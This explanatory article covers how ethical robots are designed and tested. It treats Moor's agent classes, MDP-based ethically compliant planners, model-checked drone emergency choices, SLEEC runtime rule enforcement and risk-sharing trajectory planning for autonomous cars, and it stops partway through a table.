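# Ethical robots: how they are built and tested, and why deployment has moved faster

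## What an ethical robot is, and the claim that deployment has outrun ethics

Engineers use "ethical robot" to mean a robot whose design or software takes account of how it ought to treat people. The term covers both a delivery cart that stops when someone steps in front of it and a laboratory prototype that weighs a patient's health against her right to refuse treatment. The subject draws on two fields. Robot ethics, which is much larger, is about how the people who develop, make and operate robots should behave to limit harm. Machine ethics is about how the robots themselves can behave ethically. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Machine Ethics* that the field's earliest works were less than twenty years old. Its philosophers ask whether a machine could be ethical at all, and by whose ethics, while its engineers try to build one.

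Both fields concern ethical considerations, meaning facts that bear on how a robot ought to treat someone, such as the risk of injury, whether the person has consented, and how an action would affect their privacy or dignity. A designer can know some of these facts in advance, but many emerge only while the robot is working. The robot's behavior then depends heavily on which part of it, if any, detects them.

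### One robot, layer by layer

Roboticists call the layers of hardware and software between a robot's sensors and its motors the robotics stack. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Planning chooses what to do next, from whole tasks down to a path through space. Control turns the plan into motor commands many times a second. In the classical arrangement, engineers give each part a defined job and design and tune it separately. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sums up this arrangement as "See-Think-Act".

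*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a robot that makes a good test case. The Andersons programmed Nao, a humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take medicine. Nao can find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her, and email an overseer, typically a physician. The overseer first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the medicine could do, and how long before that good is lost. The program uses these figures to calculate how far the robot is meeting or violating three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The robot's action changes as these levels change over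 time.

A patient who refuses a tablet may have thought about it and decided against it, or she may be frightened, in pain or confused. A nurse would see the difference. The robot can respond to that difference only if its perception system detects it, because the planner works only from the description that perception supplies. If that description can record "refused" but not "distressed", the planner cannot distinguish one kind of refusal from another. The Andersons' design assumes that the patient is adult and competent, which is reasonable for a first demonstration, but a working robot would have to detect whether she is. Winfield and colleagues thought this kind of detection hard even in controlled environments. They pointed out that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that the presence of a nurse changes the situation again.

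At the planning stage, the robot decides whether to accept a patient's refusal or challenge it. The Andersons gave a learning algorithm cases in which people had already judged the right decision, and it generalised from them to a principle: the robot should challenge the refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They then fixed that principle in the program. The robot can therefore respond differently to refusals that sound identical. If the tablet is a vitamin, the physician's figures for harm and lost benefit are close to zero, and the robot accepts the refusal. If it is a heart drug whose absence does damage by evening, the figures rise through the afternoon until reminding the patient again becomes preferable to staying silent. Because reminding her too often or emailing the overseer too soon would itself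 wrong her, the robot sends the email only when she could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

The robot must then turn "bring the tablet" into a stream of joint angles, speeds and forces as it crosses the room. A reach that is harmless near a healthy 40-year-old could knock over a 90-year-old who is halfway out of her chair. The controller can slow the arm or keep it further away only if the perception system has detected her frailty and the planner has set a suitable limit. If either step fails, the robot could break her hip even if it has a good principle about autonomy.

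Many newer robots lack such clean divisions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes end-to-end systems that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into low-level movement commands. One part of the model extracts features from the image, a second (usually built on a large language model) combines them with the instruction, and a third converts the result into motion. Driving software can be modular or end-to-end. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives Autoware and Baidu's Apollo as modular examples and openpilot as an end-to-end one. An engineer checking the ethics of a modular robot can read the message that passes from perception to planning and see whether "distressed" was in it. An end-to-end model may not contain any such message, so the engineer may have little evidence except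 the robot's behaviour. The three layers are still a useful list of the jobs the software has to do, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends using them to analyse and debug end-to-end systems too.

### Three things people mean by "ethical robot"

Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, distinguished the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The third is a separate subject. Even without it, the term "ethical robot" is ambiguous, because engineers build ethics into machines in two quite different ways, and arguments about ethical robots often go wrong by confusing them.

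Sometimes "ethical robot" means a robot that people have designed responsibly. The maker of the medicine robot has assessed the risks, asked residents before putting a camera in their rooms, and secured the recordings. The maker deserves credit for this, but the robot may contain no software that deals with ethics.

"Ethical robot" can also mean a robot whose engineers decide beforehand what it must never do and build in fixed limits to prevent it. For example, the arm never exceeds a certain speed, and the base stops if a person appears in its path. During operation, the robot applies these limits without weighing one consideration against another.

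An ethical robot can also mean one that reasons about ethics, though only in the sense that its software represents ethically relevant features of a situation and applies some principle to them to choose an action. The Andersons argue for this approach in Scientific American on the grounds that programmers cannot foresee every decision a care robot will face. Programmers could forbid every action that might raise an ethical concern, but then the robot would be unable to give much of the help that people want from it. The Andersons conclude that it needs principles it can apply to cases nobody listed. Whether robots should reason about ethics at all remains in dispute.

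### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The standard terms for these distinctions come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who published them in 2006. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009), which restates them for general readers, sorts agents as follows.

| Kind of agent | What puts an agent in this class | Moor's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time; robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders |
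| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, typically safety or security | A cash machine that checks the account and limits daily withdrawals; a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict | The robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting |
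| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

A robot kept within fixed limits is an implicit agent, and a robot that reasons about ethics is an explicit one. Responsible design has no row of its own because it describes the designers, though a responsible designer will usually produce at least an implicit agent. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents because he thought full agents were too ambitious a target and implicit agents too modest.

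The steps between the rows differ in size. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wrote that the step from impact agent to implicit agent is small (the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal is already an implicit agent), the step to explicit agent is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Winfield counted his own robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of each possible action before selecting one, but in the same article he called it an "ethical zombie", bound by harm-minimising rules that he and his co-workers had written into it. The medicine robot is also hard to classify. It applies a general principle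 to differing cases, which suggests an explicit agent, but it picks from a handful of options, and its designers fixed the principle before it was used with patients.

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) places most current AI applications, including self-driving vehicles, in the implicit class of Moor's scale because their moral behaviour consists of safety constraints that programmers wrote. It also reviews objections to the scale, including one from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who hold that it ties moral agency too closely to consciousness and free will, when responsibility in practice is spread across designers, operators, institutions and machines.

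Moor's scale classifies how a robot produces its behaviour, so it cannot show whether robots are getting better at acting ethically. A robot can rank high on the scale and still treat people badly. An explicit agent that has a poor principle, or that fails to perceive much of what matters, may do more harm than a simple machine that reliably stops. The useful measure is ethical capability, which is a robot's tested ability to detect ethical considerations and act on them during operation. An implicit agent can have some of this capability, and an explicit agent has it only to the extent that tests have demonstrated it.

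### The claim of 2021

In 2021 a group of researchers organised a virtual workshop on Building and Evaluating Ethical Robotic Systems at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), one of the main annual robotics conferences (IROS, 2021). In the call for papers, IROS's *ERS 2021* (2021), the organisers wrote that the deployment of robots has been accelerating in domains that matter to society, naming elder care, autonomous driving, nuclear energy production and military technology. They claimed that the ability to build robots that fit into daily life has grown over the years and "has outstripped our ability" to build robots that can account for the many ethical considerations that may arise during operation.

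The organisers asked for work "at every level of the robotics stack". Research until then had concentrated on one level. Two years earlier, Winfield and colleagues had conceded that the existing demonstrations dealt with mechanisms for making ethical choices, and that recognising when a choice has ethical weight was still an open problem. The organisers also wanted work on how users interact with the technology and how legislators could write standards that engineers can act on, and they invited philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers to contribute. Their list of topics included data sets and test suites for ethical robots.

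The 2021 claim is best read as a hypothesis by well-informed people. Samer Nashed and Justin Svegliato of the University of Massachusetts Amherst chaired the workshop, and their co-organisers included Winfield and Louise Dennis, who works on the verification of autonomous systems. But people who build ethical robots have a stake in the view that there are too few of them, and a call for papers is meant to attract papers. This one gives no figures for either side of its comparison. It also presents the four domains as applications for which people have proposed robots, which is weaker than reporting that robots already work there. Later papers have made similar claims. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), for example, asserts "a clear research gap" in real-time ethical decision control for robots. But technical papers routinely announce the gap that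 they then offer to fill, so such repetition adds little support.

### What a test of the claim would need

Testing the claim that deployment has outstripped ethics would require measuring both deployment and ethical capability, which share no unit. Measuring deployment means finding out how many robots work among people, which jobs they do, and how much human supervisors still do. Ethical capability has to be tested at each layer, because a robot that chooses well based on a wrong description of the room has not treated anyone well. The claim is also about change over time, so a gap on a single date is not enough to establish it. Deployment must have grown faster than ethical capability.

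A gap could also arise in two ways that call for different remedies. Nobody may know how to give robots the capability, or researchers may know how, at least for some tasks, but the companies and armed forces that deploy robots have not used their methods. The organisers' claim, as worded, is about what people are able to build, so the existence of unused methods would count against it, even if the robots deployed without them behaved badly.

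Moor observed that a machine may be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, and she may still be right to want to choose for herself. Testing the robot alone cannot settle whether it should have the authority to decide, because that depends on what the people affected would accept. Moor and others have also differed over what a test should examine. Moor suggested comparing a robot's decisions with those of humans or asking the robot to justify them, and preferred the justifications because humans so often disagree about ethics. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz distrust any test that looks at a machine's decisions and ignores the process behind them, and would rather verify the process. Winfield and colleagues endorsed their objection.

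The available evidence comes in ten kinds. They run very roughly from the controlled to the uncontrolled, and the last two draw on the others:

1. Mathematical models and proofs can establish that a planner obeys a stated rule, provided that the model matches the world.
2. Simulations and track tests show how motion planning and control behave in situations that the testers chose.
3. Laboratory experiments put a physical robot in a simple scene where it must predict harm and prevent it.
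4. Dataset tests score perception software, and the AI models that run robots, on prepared cases.
5. Surveys of the public, care workers and ethicists record what people think a robot should do.
6. Field trials in elder care place robots with the people they are meant to help.
7. Crash records and accident investigations cover automated driving on public roads, where nobody chose the situations.
8. Case reports describe autonomy in weapons, usually with poor access to the facts.
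9. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, assemble evidence of several kinds for a regulator or other judge; nuclear sites set the strictest test.
10. Counts of robots, studies and rules bear directly on how wide the gap is and whether it is growing.

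## Mathematical models and proofs of ethical planning

To prove anything about how a robot will choose, an engineer must first describe its situation mathematically. Planning researchers often use a Markov decision process, which has five parts. Two of these are a finite set of states the world can be in and a finite set of actions. A transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a reward to each such step, and a starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. For the medicine robot, one state might be "tablet refused once, nurse on the ward", and one action might be "ask again".

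A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. Its value at a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ of less than 1. The value of the best policy, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)], summing over every next state s′

So the robot's best action in state s is the one with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. In this model, the robot always knows which state it is in. That is a harmless assumption in a board game but a strong one on a ward where the robot has to tell a frightened patient from a determined one.

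### A planner that accepts or rejects whole policies

In the year of the 2021 workshop, its two chairs and a colleague published an ethical planner that uses this model. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, describe a system with three parts. A decision-making model describes the task and contains no ethics. An ethical context holds the facts that an ethical theory needs, such as which driving counts as hazardous. The moral principle, ρ, is a test that takes a complete policy π and returns "moral" or "immoral". The planner then solves one problem:

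maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

The planner considers only the policies that pass the ethical test and returns the one that does the task best. If no policy passes, the developer has to reconsider the task or the ethics.

Testing whole policies matters because some wrongs build up over time. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots checks each proposed action as it comes up, and Svegliato and colleagues call governors of this type myopic. Each reminder to take a tablet may look harmless when judged alone, but six in an hour is bullying. A governor would catch that only if its designers had given it a count of the earlier reminders.

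The planner encodes three ethical theories. Divine command theory, which holds that an act is wrong if a divine entity forbids it, is encoded as a list of forbidden states. A policy passes only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one. The theory of prima facie duties recognises several basic duties that can conflict, so its test can allow some neglect. The developer lists the duties, sets a penalty for neglecting each one in each state, and sets a tolerance, τ. A policy passes if its total expected penalty from start to finish is at most τ. For virtue ethics, the developer supplies examples of how moral exemplars behaved, and in each state the policy may take only actions that an exemplar took there.

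Svegliato and colleagues concede that these encodings are simplified. The first works with any list of prohibitions, whether or not they come from a deity. For an engineer, the important difference is between an absolute limit, which no amount of reward can override, and a budget, which allows some neglect of duty. The budget holds only on average, so if it permits one violation per trip, some trips may contain two.

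The planner finds the best moral policy using occupancy measures, the expected discounted numbers of times that a policy takes each action in each state. All three principles become linear constraints on those numbers, so ordinary linear programming can solve the problem. The researchers expected utilitarianism and Kantianism to need nonlinear constraints, which are harder to solve, and left both for future work. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extended the method to domains that require a moral community, roughly the set of those whose interests count.

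Ethical behaviour usually makes a robot less effective at its task. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the price of morality and define it as the largest difference in value, across all states, between the best policy overall and the best moral policy.

### An illustration with the medicine robot

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient has just refused her tablet, and the robot can choose among three policies. Its moral principle allows it to put no pressure on her beyond one more request.

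| Policy | Value for the task | Further requests | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist repeatedly | 10 | 4 | No |
| Ask once, then tell a nurse | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Wait | 5 | 0 | Yes |

Without the principle, the planner would pick insistence, which most often gets the tablet swallowed. The principle rules out that policy, so the planner picks the better of the remaining two, which is to ask once and then tell a nurse. The price of morality is 10 − 8 = 2, counting only the state in which the patient has just refused.

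A developer could instead drop the limit and subtract p points for each request. Insisting would then be worth 10 − 4p, asking once 8 − p, and waiting 5. With a penalty of half a point, the robot still insists, because insisting is worth 8 and asking once is worth 7.5. With a penalty of 4 points, it waits, and no nurse hears about the missed dose. Only a penalty between about 0.67 and 3 points produces the behaviour the developer wanted, and that range would be much harder to find in a model with thousands of states. Svegliato and colleagues keep ethics out of the reward function because small changes to it can alter behaviour a great deal. They also object that a single reward function forces the developer to weigh the task against the ethics on one scale, which here means weighing tablets swallowed against pressure on a patient.

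### Simulated drives and seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated self-driving car that crosses a small city of streets, county roads and highways. On each road, pedestrian traffic is light with a probability of 0.8 and heavy otherwise. The car can drive at the speed limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. The rewards reflect travel time, so the price of morality is roughly the extra time that following the ethics adds. The table gives it as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

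| What the car must respect | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden states: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states: speeding, or normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| A cautious exemplar | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
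| An exemplar who also avoids highways and populated places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

As expected, more prohibitions lengthened the drive and greater tolerance shortened it. One setting of divine command theory and one of virtue ethics gave identical results because, with the forbidden states excluded, the fastest remaining drive was the one the cautious exemplar would make. In these simulations, the settings mattered more than the choice of theory. Avoiding highways, the school and the college nearly doubled the time of the second trip.

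Seven planning and robotics experts who had experience with Markov decision processes but not with ethics also took part in a user study. Each received a finished model of the driving task and had to make the car meet a moral requirement. The car must never drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic, and it could commit a lesser offence (driving fast in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic) at most once in expectation. Each expert did this both by editing the reward function and by filling in duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order. With the duties, every policy was optimal and used exactly the one violation allowed. With the reward function, most policies either drove fast but broke the requirement or were needlessly slow. The mean development time was 24 minutes with the duties and 45 with the reward function.

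The study had only seven participants, and the task suited the method because "at most once in expectation" is already very nearly a tolerance. The study is still decent evidence that engineers make fewer mistakes when they can specify a limit directly. It did not test whether they could choose the right limit, because the researchers supplied it.

### Checking every run of a program

A planner of this kind produces the best moral policy for one problem at a time. Formal verification aims to prove that a program satisfies a stated property whatever happens. The usual tool is a model checker, which searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks the property. Most model checkers examine a model of the system, but some examine the program itself. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) notes that checking the program itself depends on being able to determine all of its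 executions.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this technique to ethical choices in a 2016 study, summarised in Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Their system, Ethan, puts an unmanned aircraft under the control of a rational agent, a program that stores beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. The researchers assume that the agent's plans for normal flight are ethical, because engineers have already tested or verified them. In an emergency, a separate planner sends the agent new plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent then applies an ethical policy, which ranks the principles, and picks the plan whose violations are least serious. Model checking confirmed that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available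 options were worse.

The details are easiest to follow in a 2013 forerunner, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, in which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is low on fuel, cannot find a safe landing site, and has three options. The numbers are the ranks of the violations, and higher numbers mean graver violations.

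| Landing site | Principles that the landing might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first compares the most serious violation in each option. Landing in the field with people involves a violation of severity 5, so the agent rules it out. The other two options tie at 4, but landing among the power lines also involves one of severity 3, so the agent chooses to land on the road.

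The 2013 proof covered a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. Under the rules of the air, the agent should turn right. If that fails, it can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base, each at some ethical cost. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that it covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. It confirmed four properties of this form: whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates a given principle, it also believes every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

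*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this approach over simply sorting choices into ethical and unethical, because it still works when every option is bad. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the model checker examines the same code the agent will run, but does so before the robot operates, so the proof does not slow the robot down. Dennis and colleagues meant proofs of this kind to serve as evidence for regulators such as aviation authorities.

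The ranking is crude because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan would violate a principle, not how badly. A scraped wing and a destroyed aircraft both count as damage to one's own aircraft. The Markov model handles this better, since it weighs outcomes by probability and severity. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) tries to combine the strengths of both approaches by building risk-based ethical decisions out of Petri nets, a type of formal diagram that engineers can also verify.

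### Rules with ordered exceptions

Verification happens before anyone switches the robot on. Runtime enforcement happens while it is working: a piece of software watches the system and corrects actions that would break a rule. The rules therefore have to be exact enough to run as a program, yet people who are not programmers also have to be able to discuss them. Researchers developed SLEEC rules for this purpose. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and each rule consists of a default followed by exceptions in a fixed order. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give this rule for a robot that supervises a patient's exercises:

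| Part of the rule | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| First exception | She did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage her |
| Second exception | The robot has already encouraged her | Ask her, on its screen, how she wants to go on |
| Third exception | The exercises have caused her physical problems | Tell her that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse |

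The software checks the rule's conditions from the top down, stops at the first false one and applies the last instruction it reached. If the patient has stopped early and the robot has not yet encouraged her, it encourages her. If she has stopped early, has already had encouragement and is in pain, the software reaches the bottom of the rule and the robot alerts the nurse.

The order can produce results that a casual reader would not expect. If the patient has completed all her repetitions and then feels a sharp pain in her knee, the first exception is false, so the software stops there and the robot shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of the pain, the robot begins by encouraging her to finish. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not suspend a session whenever a patient was merely unmotivated. They acknowledge that severe physical problems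 belong in the robot's main program, outside the ethical rules. That division may be sensible, but it means that nobody can judge the robot's treatment of a patient in pain from its ethical rules alone.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

The exercise rule is one of nine that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. In their scenario, the robot helps patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and training programme, and each patient's smartwatch sends it her heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Three rules cover the start of a session, including whether to close the door when the room is too warm but the patient values privacy. Two cover the training itself, and one of these lets a tired patient exercise without words of encouragement. Two apply at any time. Under one, the robot withholds medical data if the patient has not consented or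 the person asking is unauthorised. Under the other, the robot explains to a patient who asks for food between meals why she must wait. If her glucose is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. The last two rules cover mealtimes, including whether to wake a sleeping patient.

The enforcement system, SLEEC@run.time, runs alongside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. A monitor takes readings from the robot's perception system and converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules. A room temperature of 26°C or more, for instance, becomes "too warm".
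2. An enforcer passes the conditions to a server, which holds the rules as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that a computer can also execute. The server works out what the rules require.
3. An executor translates those requirements into tasks that the robot can perform.
4. The robot's behaviour manager carries out these tasks in place of whatever it had planned.

Because the rules are separate from the robot's main program, staff can replace them without rewriting the program, even while the robot is running. The paper divides the robot's situations into three regions. A situation is "ethics-respectful" if it triggers no rule, and "ethics-critical" if it triggers one and the robot can correct the problem by doing what the rule requires. It is "ethics-disregarding" if the robot cannot correct the problem, for example because no rule covers it. The first definition works only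 if the rule set is complete, which the paper states as an assumption.

To check the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics one at a time and revised the set after each interview. One expert prompted a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. The experts disagreed about the clause on withholding data, which two saw as protecting autonomy and another as a legal requirement. The researchers had chosen all four by convenience, and all worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC-based approaches. Nurses and patients would have been more likely to notice a missing rule about pain.

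The next test measured whether the software followed the rules and how long it took. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out the correct response to each from the logic of the rules. They fed the conditions directly into the monitor instead of having the robot perceive them. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine with a modest computer, and the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation connected by wifi. All 750 responses matched those the researchers had worked out, but by the same standard, showing the next exercise to the patient with the painful knee would also have counted as correct.

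The mean delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its instruction was 76.1 milliseconds, and the longest was 104. That is fast enough for deciding whether to wake someone for lunch, but it could matter for other uses, since a car at 30 mph travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds. The authors also ran 5,500 test cases on 110 artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses. The server's share of the delay grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it averaged only 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest published one they cite, with 39 rules.

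Finally, they tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions called for it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This showed that the system can run on a commercial robot. The demonstration covered only one of the nine rules, and the prototype did not yet implement time limits such as the one-minute rest.

### The limits of proof

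These results weaken the claim of 2021 for the planning layer. Researchers could verify an agent's ethical ranking in under half a minute in 2013, compute the best policy under a moral constraint by 2021, and enforce written rules in about a tenth of a second by 2026. So they have methods for making a planner respect ethical limits, at least for small problems. But all these results depend on a description of the world that people prepared beforehand, which can be wrong in several ways.

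The first is that the model may not match reality. In the medicine robot example, the value of 8 depends on how often a nurse comes when called. If the ward is short of staff at night, asking once and then telling a nurse may be worth less than waiting, but the planner will still choose it, at a calculated loss of 2. Model checking has the same weakness even when it examines the agent's own code, because the checker also needs a program that represents the agent's surroundings. Dennis and colleagues hand-wrote the planners that supplied options to their aircraft. If a planner left out a safer landing site or failed to label a danger, the agent would still satisfy every property they proved.

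Larger models would be more realistic, but they are harder to check. Dennis and colleagues left open how their method would scale beyond 54 states. The examples are still small. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) verifies a smart-home system, a robot near a human approaching a hazard, and an aircraft low on fuel. Adding ethical theories also increases computation. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that weighs several theories at once, with a test case about whether Hal may steal from Carla. Its running time tended to rise with the number of moral considerations. The agents researchers have verified also consist of explicit rules and beliefs, which end-to-end models lack.

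The ethical rules may be wrong or incomplete. Dennis and colleagues concluded from their proof that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices", but the proof covers only whether the choices follow from the ranking, and the ranking can contain mistakes. In one emergency in their article, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome (4) and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the mildest (1), but the printed program reverses these ranks. This is probably an error in the listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent behaved as intended. But an agent that applied the printed numbers under the article's rule would steer into the manned aircraft. If engineers had derived the properties to be checked from the same numbers, the model checker would have found no fault.

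Omissions are harder to find than mistakes. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls an agent ethically complete if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer did not anticipate, and doubts that rules written in advance can achieve this. Nallur also criticises the 2016 study for assuming that the agent operates in one foreseen context and that only one plan could apply. The criticism about plans seems mistaken, since the agent's main job is to compare them, but the one about contexts is fair. The 2013 version assumes that designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. It acknowledges that where two contexts overlap, the agent may have no way to tell which of two violations is worse. A care robot would meet such overlaps daily, for example when a patient in the middle of her exercises receives a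 visitor who asks about her health.

Ethan also uses ethical reasoning only in emergencies, on the assumption that normal operation is already ethical. This suits an aircraft with a detailed rulebook but not the medicine robot, because the ethics matters most when a patient refuses a tablet, which is an ordinary event.

Finally, all of these methods assume that perception is correct. In a 2018 survey of implemented ethical reasoning systems, Dennis and Fisher noticed that the case studies for the rule-based systems, including their own, either gathered evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made. The model checker proves properties about what the agent believes, so an agent that mistakes a field full of people for an empty one can choose to land there without violating any of them. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately bypassed the robot's perception to keep it from influencing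 their results, so their 750 correct responses do not show how often the robot would detect that a patient was in pain.

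## Simulation and track tests of ethical motion planning and control

A robot that has decided to bring a patient her tablet still has to choose a path and a speed, and both affect the people nearby. A car must make similar choices when it overtakes a cyclist. Pulling further out gives the cyclist more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Following her closely until the road clears saves the passengers a few seconds but leaves less time to brake if she falls. Driving faster makes any collision worse, mostly for whoever is outside the car. Even when no crash is imminent, each choice shifts a little risk from one person to another. Because many cars run the same software, a slight bias in lane position could injure many more cyclists over millions of trips.

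Engineers often define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, a 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.8 is a risk of 0.016. This definition contains an ethical assumption, because it treats a likely bruise and an unlikely death as equal when the two products are the same.

### The trolley objection

Much of the debate about ethical cars has been about unavoidable crashes. It borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a typical car version, the car must either hit a child or swerve and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine survey put similar dilemmas to the public.

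Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* objects that the trolley problem obscures how autonomous cars work and which ethical problems they raise. The bystander in the thought experiment knows where everyone is and who will die, whereas a car has only probabilities that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, that she will step into the road, and that braking will be enough. Brookings proposes instead the partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the robot does not know which state it is in and has to act on probabilities. Svegliato and colleagues designed their ethical planner on the assumption that the robot always knows its state.

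The objection is a good argument against treating trolley cases as typical, but ordinary driving still involves ethical choices, since a car that acts on probabilities decides who bears how much risk. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) criticise research for often concentrating on rare dilemmas and neglecting routine decisions such as overtaking cyclists. They propose judging these decisions by whether the car's behaviour follows human reasons, meaning people's values, intentions and expectations.

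Extreme cases can still expose a bad principle. The engineer Noah Goodall imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises expected harm would hit the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Even if this dilemma never occurs, the same car would routinely leave helmeted riders less room when it drove between a rider with a helmet and one without.

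### A planner that shares out risk

The best-known attempt to build risk distribution into motion planning comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps as it drives:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each one would impose on every road user.
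2. It sorts the trajectories into levels of validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk stays available only as a last resort.
3. It gives each trajectory in the best available level a cost, which combines risk, travel time and comfort. If no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step and starts again.

The maximum acceptable risk can stop the car from overtaking a group of cyclists when it could safely stay behind them. This limit cannot be zero, because the car would then never move.

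A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a spread of uncertainty around each prediction, and this gives the probability of a collision. The harm estimate starts from the change in speed that a collision would force on each party:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two parties' directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 mph and the car's by 1.4 mph. A statistical model fitted to American crash records then estimates harm from the change in speed and the area of impact. It treats people inside vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists.

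Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, sex and other personal characteristics, as ethics committees had asked. This prevents the car from choosing a victim by age, but also from giving a frail pedestrian extra room.

The risk part of the cost has four terms:

| Term | What the planner calculates | What the term favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes (J_B) | The average risk across all road users | The lowest total risk |
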